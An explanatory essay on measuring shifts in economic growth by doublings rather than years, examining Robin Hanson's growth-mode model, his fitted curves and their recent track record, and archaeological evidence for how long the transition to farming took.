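# Measuring how sharply economic growth changes: doublings instead of years

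## What does it mean to measure a change in economic growth in doublings?

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. Economists usually state it as a percentage per year, and in recent decades the world economy has mostly grown by 3 or 4% a year. For nearly all of human history, growth was far slower. It appears to have sped up greatly twice, first after some foragers took up farming about 10,000 years ago and again with the Industrial Revolution of the last few centuries.

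Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes the shifts to farming and to industry as sudden because, he argues, each took less time than the previous economy needed to double its output. In years, both were slow. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and industrial growth took generations to reach its modern pace. Hanson and others have used the same comparison to guess how quickly growth might change if machines replaced most human labour.

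### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy that grows at a steady percentage rate doubles at regular intervals, whatever its size. The length of the interval is the doubling time, and it follows from the growth rate:

doubling time = ln 2 / growth rate ≈ 0.693 / growth rate

Here the growth rate is a fraction per year (0.03 for 3%), and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 1% a year an economy takes 69 years to double, and at 7% it takes about 10. The formula can also be used to find the growth rate from the doubling time. A doubling time of 15 years implies growth of 4.6% a year, and one of 900 years implies 0.077%. The formula is exact only for growth that compounds continuously. For the yearly percentages that statisticians publish, the exact doubling time is slightly longer, by about four months at 3%.

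The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 20 and 22 years. A doubling time is how long the economy would take to double if its current growth rate held, so it measures the current pace, like a car's speed in kilometres per hour. During a period of rapid change the rate does not hold, so an economy can briefly have a doubling time of 60 years without taking 60 years to double.

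The number of doublings over a period is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which output grew. Eightfold growth is three doublings, and thousandfold growth is almost exactly ten.

### World product and growth modes

World product is the total output of all economies. For recent decades, statisticians can add it up from national accounts. Earlier periods have no such accounts, so economic historians infer output mostly from population estimates. Much of this discussion relies on a series built by Brad DeLong, an economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley. In a reprint of that work at Equitable Growth, DeLong describes combining population totals with "largely-Malthusian" estimates of output per head. "Malthusian" refers to Thomas Malthus's view that any gain in output soon feeds a larger population and leaves the average person about as poor as before. If that held for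 most of history, output rose and fell with population, so population can be used to estimate output. DeLong notes that the published population estimates are mostly close together, except for one for around 5000 BC that is about eight times the others, and he warns that their agreement does not make them correct.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) used DeLong's series, replaced its oldest entries with newer population estimates that draw on genetic evidence, and expressed the series in subsistence incomes. Ege Erdil explains in *Phase transitions and AGI* that this unit is the number of people who could live at subsistence level on a given amount of production. Four million foragers living near subsistence therefore have a world product of about four million, while a rich modern population has a world product many times its own size.

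A doubling of output has consisted of different things at different times. In prehistory it meant roughly twice as many people. In the twentieth century, world product grew 37-fold in the series Hanson used, or 5.2 doublings. Population about quadrupled, which accounts for about two of those doublings, and higher output per person accounts for the other three or so. Counting in doublings puts both kinds of growth on one scale but hides this difference.

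Hanson divides the long record into growth modes, which are long periods when output grows at a roughly steady rate. On this view, the world economy has seen thousands of large changes, but only a handful, including farming and industry, altered its underlying growth rate. Writing and computers were important but did not alter it. Hanson's 2008 essay for general readers, *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum, gives round figures for the three modes. The growth rates in the table are calculated from his doubling times, and the speed-up factor is the old mode's doubling time divided by the new mode's.

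| Growth mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | 0.0003% | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | 0.08% | about 250 |
| Industry | about 15 years | 4.6% | about 60 |

The foraging figure follows from Hanson's population figures, which rise from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million modern humans over roughly 2 million years. That is a 400-fold increase, or 8.6 doublings, at about 230,000 years each. This average describes the pace of any particular millennium only if growth was fairly steady over the whole period, as Hanson assumes. The 15-year figure fits the decades after 1950 better than the present, when the IMF's growth rates imply a doubling time of 20 years or more.

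Not everyone accepts that the modes are distinct. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, takes it as undisputed that the industrial period has been far shorter and far faster than those before it, but leaves open whether its speed came from a new mode or from one long, continuous acceleration. Doublings can be counted in either case, but a transition is hard to define without distinct modes, which provide the steady periods of growth before and after it.

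Hanson wrote in the IEEE Spectrum essay that each switch between growth modes took much less time than the economy had needed to double under the previous mode, with the switch to agriculture taking a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries.

### Three ways to count

Suppose a change in growth took 150 years. That is brief for an economy that doubles every 900 years, because it is only a sixth of a doubling, in which output would ordinarily grow by about 12%. It is very long for an economy that doubles every 15 years, because it is ten doublings, enough for output to grow about a thousandfold.

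The number of doublings a transition took depends on which doublings one counts, and there are at least three reasonable choices. One can divide the length of the transition by the doubling time of the growth mode before it, which gives the old-doubling ratio. One can count how many times output actually doubled between the start and the end, which gives the output doublings. Or one can divide the length of the transition by the doubling time of the mode that comes after.

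A hypothetical economy shows how much the results can differ. It starts out doubling every 900 years. Over the next 300 years, its growth rate rises by a constant proportion, about 1.4% a year, until the economy doubles every 15 years. Growth of 0.0770% in one year becomes 0.0781% in the next, and eventually reaches 4.6%.

Two of the counts need only a division. The old-doubling ratio is 300/900, or 0.33. The transition lasted 300/15, or 20, doublings of the new mode.

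The output doublings take more work because the pace changes throughout. At the start the economy completes 1/900 of a doubling each year. After t years that yearly fraction has grown by a factor of 60^(t/300), since it has to reach 60 times its old value when t is 300. Adding up the fractions over the whole transition gives an integral:

output doublings = ∫₀³⁰⁰ (1/900) × 60^(t/300) dt = (300/900) × (60 − 1) / ln 60 ≈ 4.8

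So output doubles 4.8 times over the 300 years and ends up 28 times as large as it began. It doubles only 1.2 times in the first 200 years, and half of the 4.8 doublings come in the last 50. If growth had stayed at its old rate for all 300 years, output would have risen by 26%.

The figure of 4.8 doublings depends on how the growth rate got from one level to the other. If it rises by the same number of percentage points every year, growth is already fast after a few decades. The average rate is then halfway between the old and the new, which gives 300 × ½ × (1/900 + 1/15), or about 10 doublings. If instead the doubling time falls steadily, by just under three years each year, growth stays slow until almost the end and output doubles only 1.4 times.

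| Path over the 300 years | Doubling time after 100 years | Doubling time after 200 years | Output doublings | Output grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time falls in a straight line | 605 years | 310 years | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Growth rate rises by a constant proportion | 230 years | 59 years | 4.8 | 28 |
| Growth rate rises in a straight line | 44 years | 22 years | 10.2 | 1,150 |

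On all three paths, the doubling time falls from 900 years to 15 over 300 years. Each path has an old-doubling ratio of 0.33, but output grows less than threefold on one and more than a thousandfold on another.

If growth stayed at the old rate for the full 300 years and jumped at the last moment, output would double 0.33 times. If the jump came on the first day, output would double 20 times. As long as growth stays between the old and new rates, the number of output doublings must fall between the transition's length in old doubling times and its length in new ones. Those two lengths always differ by a factor equal to the speed-up, here 60. A larger speed-up leaves more room for a transition to look short in old doubling times and long in new ones.

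The counts also require different data. With good estimates of world product at the start and end of a transition, one can skip the integral and calculate output doublings as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between them. Without those estimates, a figure for output doublings relies on a guess about the path of output. The old-doubling ratio requires only the length of the transition and one earlier doubling time. This is an advantage for prehistory, which has no year-by-year record of output, but any error in the earlier doubling time carries over into the ratio.

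### Which count Hanson's claim uses

Hanson says that the old-doubling ratio, which compares a change with the pace of life people knew before it, was well below one for both transitions. *Phase transitions and AGI* interprets the historical record the same way and concludes that such shifts can be surprisingly quick relative to the changes that people within a mode are used to. But Erdil worked from Hanson's graph, so his agreement supports this interpretation without adding data.

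The ratio can be low even if the economy grows a great deal during the transition, as the invented case shows. It can also be low when no one alive would have called the change sudden, since 300 years is ten or twelve generations. "Much less time" also covers two rather different results. If "a few" means two to four, a few millennia are about 1% of a 250,000-year doubling time, while a few centuries are 22 to 44% of a 900-year one. Both ratios are below one, but only the farming ratio is so low that moderate errors in the dates could hardly matter.

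The same spans are much longer when measured in doublings of the growth mode that followed. A few millennia are two to four doublings of a farming economy, and a few centuries are 13 to 27 doublings of an industrial one. By this measure, one could fairly call both transitions gradual.

Other counts of doublings in Hanson's work are easy to confuse with these. In the IEEE Spectrum essay, the economy doubles nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, but those totals measure how much growth each mode contained, not how long the switches took. Hanson also expresses speed-ups as doublings of the growth rate itself, so a 60-fold speed-up would be 5.9 doublings. AI researcher Paul Christiano's test for a slow or fast takeoff compares the time that output takes to double at an earlier and a later stage, which is closer to the output doublings than to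 Hanson's ratio.

### Where a transition starts and ends

All three counts require a defined start and end to the transition. The invented case has exact endpoints, but in real data a drift in growth from 0.077% to 0.08% a year can't be seen among the effects of harvests, plagues and wars. The approach to the new rate is just as hard to pinpoint.

All of these measures depend on the rule used to date the transition. Take the same 300 years, with the growth rate rising by a constant proportion each year. A cautious historian might start the transition when growth has doubled from its old rate and end it when growth has reached half of its new rate. The growth rate takes 51 years to double on this path, so the rule cuts 51 years from each end and leaves a transition of 198 years. The old-doubling ratio falls from 0.33 to 0.22, and the length in the new mode's doublings falls from 20 to 13.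 The output doublings fall by more than half, from 4.8 to 2.3, because growth was fastest in the years cut from the end.

Which "old" doubling time we choose can matter as much. By the historian's starting date, the economy was already doubling every 450 years. Dividing 198 by 450 instead of 900 gives a ratio of 0.44, which is twice as high. Ratios are comparable across transitions only if the old doubling time always comes from the earlier mode's steady period, before growth began to speed up.

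The transitions to farming and industry can each be dated in several ways. Hanson notes that populations living on domesticated plants and animals seem to have grown for several millennia before they came to dominate world output around 5000 BC. The farming transition could be dated from the earliest farmers, or from when they were numerous enough to noticeably change the world total. For industry, the end date is uncertain. Hanson fitted two curves to the record, and industry takes over in 1903 in one and in 2020 in the other.

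Hanson's own statements of the claim vary accordingly. In an interview published by Fox Business, *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests* (2016), he said that the economy started doubling 50 or more times faster "within a previous doubling time", which is true if the ratio is below one. *Flexible Law Wins*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, makes the stronger claim that doubling times fell by a factor of more than 150 within a quarter of a previous doubling time. For industry, a quarter of the previous doubling time of 900 years is 225 years, which is a defensible length. The factor of 150 is harder to defend, because it implies a doubling time of 6 years, or growth of nearly 12% a year, and the world economy has never sustained anything close to that. One of Hanson's fitted curves does have industry eventually doubling every 6.3 years, but on that curve the world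 is still in the middle of the transition, and the transition's length is not yet known.

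## Why would a change of growth mode be short compared with the doubling time before it?

The figure of 6.3 years comes from a paper Hanson wrote in 1998 and revised several times in 2000, in which he fitted curves to two million years of world product. The paper also gives a simple reason to expect a transition to take less than one doubling time of the old economy. A new way of producing things starts small and grows at its own fast rate within the old economy. The time it needs to become most of the economy depends on that rate and hardly at all on the old economy's slower rate.

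### A fast sector inside a slow economy

Suppose an economy that doubles every 900 years gains a new sector, a thousandth of its size, that doubles every 15 years. If the two do not affect each other, total output is their sum, and the total growth rate is the average of their growth rates, weighted by their shares of output.

| Years elapsed | New sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
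|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 150 | 48% | 2.2% |
| 200 | 90% | 4.2% |

The new sector grows at 4.6% a year throughout, but for the first 50 years it is too small to show up in the total. Its share then rises from 10% to 90% in 97 years, about a ninth of the old doubling time. If the old economy had doubled every 9,000 years, the same rise would have taken 95 years, about a hundredth of the old doubling time.

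Hanson points out that many things grow faster than the economy around them, but almost all of them slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. A new growth mode is a rare exception that changes the economy so deeply that total growth speeds up to match it. To explain why the economy did not grow that fast earlier, Hanson suggests that a mode may need an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. Or perhaps the number of chances to discover a new mode rises with the size of the economy.

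If this is right, the new mode should be detectable before it matters, as something small that already grows at about the rate the whole economy will reach later. Hanson suggests that science played this role for industry. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world product took around a century to double. The number of engineers in the United States doubled every 10 years, and the number of "important" discoveries every 20. Hanson says the match only weakly suggests a link, which seems right, since anyone looking for a 15-year doubling time has many series to choose from.

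### The data

Hanson used 54 estimates of world product, running from 2 million BC to AD 2000. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, he was the first to study output, as opposed to population, over such a span. Most of the estimates come from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). De Long's entries for the time before 10,000 BC were based on a single source from 1960. Hanson replaced them with two estimates, of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC.

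Only about four of the dates come before 5000 BC, while sixteen fall between 1900 and 2000. The foraging growth rate therefore depends on a few guesses.

De Long's preferred series, which Hanson used, also adjusts growth after 1800 for new kinds of goods. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. To allow for them, he multiplied the growth of output per head since then by four, a number he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. In his table, this adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth in every year after 1800. Without the adjustment, the world economy grew 19-fold in the twentieth century rather than 37-fold. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses the series without the adjustment.

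### Two curves fitted to the record

Hanson fitted his curves by minimizing squared errors in the logarithm of output, so a 10% error counts the same in 3000 BC as in AD 2000. His simpler curve is a sum of four exponentials, like the example above but with more sectors. The speed-up factors in the table are calculated from his doubling times. The last column is his measure of how far each term raised world product above what the earlier terms alone would have produced.

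| Term | Doubling time | Becomes the largest term | Speed-up factor | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | – | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 270 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 | more than 6.3 |

The 58-year term does not correspond to any recognisable kind of economy. Hanson thinks it is there only because a sum of exponentials makes every transition fairly sharp, and the change to industry was too slow to fit that shape. With three terms instead of four, the curve fits visibly much worse.

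Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, takes the model to mean that the growth processes behind every economic revolution already existed in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, and differed only in how long they took to reach a measurable size. The equations do imply this, but the model is also compatible with modes that began much later. Traced back in time, the industrial term of the sum falls below one person's subsistence income around 1400, and the farming term does so around 23,000 BC. Deleting each term before its date would leave the fit unchanged.

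To allow a slow transition without an extra mode, Hanson replaced the sum with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists use to combine inputs such as labour and machinery:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x stands for the old mode, y for the new one and a for the CES power. When a = 1, the formula is the sum of x and y. As a rises, C gets closer to whichever of x and y is larger, and growth switches almost instantly from the old rate to the new. As a falls towards zero, the switch takes longer. Hanson combined foraging with farming this way, then combined the result with industry.

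| Mode | Doubling time | Overtakes the old mode | Speed-up factor | Doublings of output | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – | – | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Hanson interprets a power above 1 as a sign that the new mode mostly replaced the old one, and a power below 1 as a sign that the two helped each other. Farmers and foragers competed for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology then improved farming. Both accounts are plausible, but the economics behind the formula gives them only weak support. In textbook production theory the power can't exceed 1, because at 1 the two inputs are already perfect substitutes, so the 2.4 for farming is best taken as a description of the curve's shape.

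Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES curve, which has an 8.5% smaller total squared error. These percentages probably refer to the logarithm of output, where a large miss in output is only a small percentage. They can't be average errors in output itself. In De Long's series, world product fell by 9% between 1000 and 1300, while a farming economy that doubles every 909 years would have grown by 26%, so the curve must miss at least one of those two dates by about 15%. Misses like this between 200 BC and 1300 are enough to push the average over all 54 points above 2%. Hanson says the main errors are fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which neither curve tries to capture.

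The tables above are from the May 2000 version of the paper. Part of an earlier draft, written before Hanson replaced the prehistoric data, survives because the programmer Hal Finney (2000) quoted its tables on a mailing list that March, in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*. In that draft the foraging economy doubled every 130,000 years, against 224,000 in the May version, but the farming and industry figures were almost identical. The abstract of Hanson's December 2000 version describes the same two models, again with farming substituting for hunting and industry complementing farming. It says only that the record "weakly suggests" a faster mode within a century, whereas the May version said that conclusion was hard to escape. In a message from September 2001, Finney (2001) gives the doubling times as 224,000, 904 and 6.3 years. The 904 differs from May's 909, so he was presumably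 using the later version, whose estimates had barely changed.

### From the CES power to a length in years

Hanson's paper does not say how long each transition lasted, but his parameters determine it. In the CES model, the economy's growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, and the new mode's weight in that average is

w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

When w is 10%, growth has covered 10% of the distance from the old rate to the new one. Dividing the new mode's weight by the old mode's gives

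w / (1 − w) = (y/x)^a

Every time y doubles relative to x, the right-hand side grows by a factor of 2^a. At a weight of 10% it equals 1/9, and at 90% it equals 9, so it has to grow 81-fold in between. Since 81 is 2^6.34, this takes 6.34/a doublings of y relative to x. The old mode hardly grows in the meantime, so each of those doublings takes about one doubling time of the new mode:

length from 10% to 90% ≈ 6.34 × new doubling time / a

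Over time, w follows an S-shaped logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Allowing for the old mode's own growth lengthens both transitions by less than 1%. The following table shows the arithmetic for Hanson's CES parameters.

| | Farming | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Length from 10% to 90% | about 2,400 years | about 430 years |
| Dates | about 6060 to 3650 BC | about 1806 to 2234 |
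| Old-doubling ratio | 0.011 | 0.47 |
| Length in new doubling times | 2.7 | 68 |
| Output doublings | 1.3 | 34 |

Both old-doubling ratios are below one, as Hanson's claim requires. For industry, though, the ratio depends on the start and end points chosen for the transition. If the transition runs from 1% to 99% instead, it takes about 895 years, and the ratio is 0.98.

The 34 output doublings are also odd, since the economy would complete only about ten of them by 2026 and the other 24 by 2234. On the same curve, the industrial term already has a tenth of the weight in 1806, but it is only about one fourteen-billionth as large as the farming term, which is less than one person's subsistence income. With a power as low as 0.094, y clearly no longer represents a real sector of the economy. The picture of a small, fast-growing sector works for farming and for the plain sum, but for industry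 the CES curve mainly describes how gradually growth rose.

The sum of four exponentials fits nearly as well but gives different transition lengths. On that curve, the growth rate had moved 10% of the way from the farming rate to the industrial rate by about 1696 and 90% by about 1961. That span is 265 years, or 0.31 of the old doubling time. For the transition to farming, the sum gives about 5,500 years, or 0.024 of the old doubling time. Both ratios are below one in both models, but the industrial transition ended two generations ago in this model and still has two centuries to run in the other.

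Hanson has given two different accounts of the transitions' relative sharpness. In an essay that a blog reposted as *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2006), the change to industry was more gradual than the change to farming, as the CES powers imply. But *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes the two as about equally smooth, with growth accelerating from around 100,000 years ago to nearly full farming speed about 5,000 years ago, much as it did from 1600 to 1900. Those dates make the farming transition 0.42 times as long as the doubling time before it, and the industrial transition 0.33 times. For the CES model to stretch the farming transition over 95,000 years, its power would have to be about 0.06 instead of 2.4. Choosing between the two accounts would take archaeological evidence, because the growth curve has too few points before 5000 BC.

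### What a low ratio adds once the speed-up is known

Dividing the length by the old doubling time gives a formula for the old-doubling ratio:

old-doubling ratio ≈ 6.34 / (a × speed-up factor)

With a plain sum (a = 1), any speed-up of more than about sevenfold makes the transition shorter than the doubling time before it. Hanson's speed-ups are 246 and 144. If farming grew hundreds of times faster than foraging and spread by growing at its own rate, we should expect a transition much shorter than a foraging doubling time.

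In another blog post, *The Great Cycle Rule*, Hanson lists the short transitions and the similar size of the speed-ups as separate patterns in the sequence of modes. If his model is right, these are not independent evidence, since large speed-ups make short transitions likely.

The ratio is still somewhat informative, because *a* could have been very low. Customs, land rights or the slow spread of skills might have held a new mode back for many of its own doubling times. The ratio would reach one only if *a* were about 0.026 for farming and 0.044 for industry. The estimate for farming is 2.4, more than 90 times that threshold, while the estimate for industry is only twice its threshold. A ratio below one is therefore a strong finding about farming, if the dates are anywhere near right, but a rather weak one about industry.

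A better way to compare the sharpness of the two transitions is to divide each one's length by the new doubling time. The result, 6.34/a, does not depend on the speed-up. By that measure, industry's transition was about 25 times as drawn out as farming's, a difference we can't see if we only know that both took less than one old doubling.

The value of a for industry might also be so low because countries industrialised at different times. Britain did so generations before Japan, and Japan generations before China. Adding up national transitions that start at different dates produces a slow world transition even if each country's was quick. The CES power can't separate the spread of industry between countries from the pace of change within them.

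### How the model has done since

Hanson tested both curves by refitting them to only the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with actual growth in the twentieth century. The sum of four exponentials forecast 35-fold growth between 1900 and 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES curve, which he prefers, forecast 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial midpoint at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the final doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as the 6.3 from the full data. Hanson concluded that the model's growth rates are more reliable than its dates.

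Growth since then casts doubt on the growth rate too. When Finney read the March draft, he questioned whether industry could sustain a doubling time of 6.3 years, since the slower figures from the sum of exponentials seemed more reasonable. Hanson (2000) replied on the same list that the world was still in the middle of the transition, where growth is only half of what it will be at the end. He argued that a 15-year doubling time over the previous half-century was therefore consistent with the model. The average does fit, since the CES curve implies a doubling time of 16 years from 1950 to 2000. But the curve also requires growth to keep rising, and by 2000 actual growth had been falling for some time.

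The next table compares average annual growth in De Long's preferred series with the growth the two curves imply. The last row uses Roodman's finding that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Its bracketed number adds 0.7 percentage points for new kinds of goods, to match De Long's adjustment.

| Period | Estimated growth | CES curve | Sum of four exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 5.2% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
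| 1960–1970 | 5.7% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 1970–1980 | 4.4% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.0% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.6% (4.3%) | 5.2% | 4.5% |

Actual growth peaked in the 1960s and then fell, while the CES curve rises in every period. The curve implies growth of 5.5% a year by 2020, its midpoint, and 5.7% by 2026. Even with the extra 0.7 points, the IMF's figures for 2025 and 2026 come to only 4.2% and 3.8%. In a comment on *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, a reader dates the world economy's latest full doubling to 1997–2021, which is 24 years. On the CES curve, a doubling that began in 1997 would have ended around 2010.

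The sum of four exponentials has held up better. Its industrial mode was close to its full growth rate by the 1960s, so it implies roughly constant growth of about 4.5%. That is near the adjusted figure for 2000–2019 and somewhat too high for the last two years. Growth of output per person in the most advanced economies also looks more like a plateau. It has averaged about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

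It's too early to rule out the CES curve entirely, because it describes a transition lasting centuries, though it already fails to match centuries of ups and downs in the farming era. In a copy of his 2004 essay on the extropy-chat mailing list, Robin Hanson wrote that the economy was only "slowly approaching" a six-year doubling time. Finney took the model to mean that the doubling time would fall from about 20 years to about 6 over the next few decades, but the curve falls much more slowly. With Hanson's parameters, the doubling time would still be about 11 years in 2050 and would not reach 7 until 2234. Even so, growth would have to rise by more than half from its present rate to return to the curve, and then keep rising.

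Even a plateau may be the wrong description. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that American productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, has risen by steady amounts instead of steady percentages. If world output grew the same way, its growth rate would fall within the industrial mode as the economy got larger, and the mode would have no fixed doubling time to put in the formula. But their evidence is mainly about productivity in one country, and world output also grows through population and investment.

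### Eight parameters and half a logistic curve

Each of Hanson's curves has eight free parameters. The sum has a starting level and a growth rate for each of its four terms, and the CES curve has the same for each of its three terms, plus two powers. A hyperbolic curve, the main rival, has only two or three. Hanson gives its average error as 10%, and his best-fitting version goes to infinity in 2004. An error of 10% is much worse than 1.7%, but a curve with more parameters should fit more closely, whatever the true process was.

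In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one reader complains that researchers in this area, Hanson included, rarely use a systematic measure of fit that weighs closeness to the data against the number of parameters. The 54 points also contain less information than 54 independent points would. When output stays below the curve for centuries, as it did after about AD 200, the errors at several neighbouring dates amount to a single miss. Hanson's May version neither penalises the extra parameters nor allows for these runs of errors, as a proper comparison would.

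The estimated length of the industrial transition depends on the choice of parameters. Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve looks like simple exponential growth. At this stage in the CES model, the world's growth rate rises by about 1% of itself each year, so 2% growth becomes 2.02% the next year. Data from this stage can show how fast the growth rate is rising, but they give little indication of where it will stop. Final doubling times of 6, 10 or 15 years would produce much the same data until growth began to level off. Hanson's estimate of 6.3 years is therefore mostly an extrapolation, as is the similar estimate from the data to 1900, because both rely on data from before the midpoint.

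If growth has levelled off at 3 or 4% a year, the transition to industry ended earlier and at a lower growth rate than the CES curve implies. The speed-up would be about 40 instead of 144, and the length would be closer to the 265 years of the sum than to 430. The old-doubling ratio would be around 0.3.

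## How many doublings did the change from foraging to farming take?

In Hanson's fitted curve, the change to farming took about 2,400 years, roughly 1% of the time a foraging economy took to double. The curve has only about four data points before 5000 BC, so both the length of the change and the doubling time need checking against other evidence. Archaeological dates from seeds, bones and settlements suggest that the change took between 2,000 and 8,000 years. The foraging doubling time is much less certain, with estimates ranging from about 1,700 to 230,000 years. At the lowest estimate, the change to farming took longer than one doubling.

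### The length of the change

Southwest Asia, where people first grew wheat and barley, has some of the best evidence of this change. Wild cereal ears shatter when ripe and scatter their grain, while domestic ears stay whole until someone threshes them. Threshing leaves a rough scar where the ear breaks. Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026) report in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* that unusually large grains appear at many sites from 9700–8700 BC, but non-shattering ears became dominant only in 7500–6300 BC.

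At el-Hemmeh, a site in southern Jordan, barley and emmer wheat were wild in a settlement of 9400–8700 BC and domestic in a later one of 7500–7000 BC, so the change there took at most 2,400 years. Yet the wild barley grains were already almost as broad as the domestic ones, averaging 2.40 mm against 2.47 mm. Carbon isotopes in the grains, which indicate how much water the plants had, suggest that some wild barley grew large grains because it stood in wetter ground. Large grains are therefore a poor sign that farming had begun, and 9700 BC may be too early a starting date.

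*On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* estimates that the whole process took 3,000 to 4,000 years for wheat and barley, while *Resilience at the Transition to Agriculture* cites a model in which it took up to 2,000. The long estimates rely on the slowly rising share of non-shattering remains, and *When half is more than the whole* warns against a simple reading of those shares. Some caution is needed because about a tenth of the scars on modern wild barley look domestic.

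For an economic transition, population growth matters more than genetic changes in crops, and the two could happen far apart in time. In northern China, Stevens, Zhuang and Fuller (2024), in *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement*, place the domestication of millet between 8300 and 4300 BC but most of the population growth between 5000 and 2000 BC. They attribute the growth mainly to better crops and animals. By their estimate, domestication eventually raised the yield of broomcorn millet by 546% and that of foxtail millet by 1,180%, but the gains built up over thousands of years. The largest settlements covered 10 to 12 hectares before 5000 BC, and some covered hundreds of hectares by 2500–2000 BC.

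Population also rose slowly in the Levant and eastern Anatolia, where *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C* finds a constant increase over a long period and no sudden jump during domestication. Growth could be much faster where farming arrived from elsewhere, a surge archaeologists call the Neolithic demographic transition. According to the theory described in *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans*, settled life and a cereal-rich diet raised births, and the population grew by 1 to 2% a year, but disease and poor nutrition then raised deaths until growth stopped. Cemetery evidence supports the rise in births. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites an estimate, based on a comparison of 200 cemeteries, that births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10.

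A single region growing 1% a year could complete its surge of four doublings in about 300 years. The world as a whole would take longer because farming had to spread. Stevens and colleagues estimate that it usually spread about 25 km per generation. At that pace, covering 3,500 km, roughly the distance from Jordan to Britain, would take 140 generations, or 3,500 years if a generation is 25 years.

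For the world as a whole, the change could reasonably be dated from about 8000 BC, when Hanson's IEEE Spectrum essay places the first farmers, to about 5000 BC, when farming overtakes foraging on his curves. That is 3,000 years, but these dates fit the archaeology only loosely. When his two curves are traced back to 8000 BC, the farming term is already 7 to 9% the size of the foraging term, equivalent to about 300,000 people, but non-shattering cereals were not yet dominant anywhere in the Fertile Crescent. There may have been fewer farmers, whose numbers doubled faster than once every 900 years, as the regional surges suggest. A much broader definition would run 7,700 years, from the first large grains in 9700 BC to the end of the Chinese expansion in 2000 BC.

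### The doubling time of foragers

Hanson's 8.6 foraging doublings depend on two rough population estimates, 10,000 at the start and 4 million at the end. Errors in these estimates change the number of doublings less than proportionally, because it depends on the logarithm of their ratio. If the world had 100,000 people two million years ago instead of 10,000, the doubling time would rise from 230,000 years to about 370,000.

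The one estimate in between, of half a million people, makes foraging growth look steadier than the evidence warrants. Hanson's source dates it only to between 1 million and 500,000 BC, and he used the midpoint, 750,000 BC. With that date, the population doubles about every 220,000 years before then and every 250,000 years afterward. Dating the estimate to 1 million BC instead gives doubling times of 180,000 and 330,000 years, which means growth slowed, while dating it to 500,000 BC gives 270,000 and 160,000 years, which means growth sped up.

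The starting date of the foraging mode makes a larger difference. Erdil allows that the mode may have begun only about 200,000 years ago, roughly when anatomically modern humans evolved. If the population was about 10,000 then, the same 8.6 doublings fit into 188,000 years, and each took about 22,000. The start could be later still. Roodman's work for Open Philanthropy treats the evolution of language, 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, as arguably the point when human society took on its modern character. Growth from 10,000 people to 4 million since then would mean a doubling about every 4,400 years. But people had reached Asia and Australia by then, so there were probably more than 10,000 of them, and the true doubling time would be longer.

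The late start of 200,000 years ago seems better for this purpose because the old doubling time is supposed to represent the economy that farming replaced. We can learn little about that economy from the growth of protohuman populations a million years earlier.

### The range of ratios

The table divides four possible lengths of the change by the two doubling times. The output doublings assume that the growth rate rose by a constant proportion each year until the economy doubled every 900 years. The lower number in each pair is based on a starting doubling time of 230,000 years, and the higher one on 22,000 years.

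| Definition of the transition | Length | Ratio if foragers doubled every 230,000 years | Ratio if foragers doubled every 22,000 years | Output doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short estimate of cereal domestication | 2,000 years | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.4–0.7 |
| First farmers to farming's lead in world output | 3,000 years | 0.013 | 0.14 | 0.6–1.0 |
| Long estimate of cereal domestication | 4,000 years | 0.017 | 0.18 | 0.8–1.3 |
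| First large grains to the end of the Chinese expansion | 7,700 years | 0.033 | 0.35 | 1.5–2.6 |

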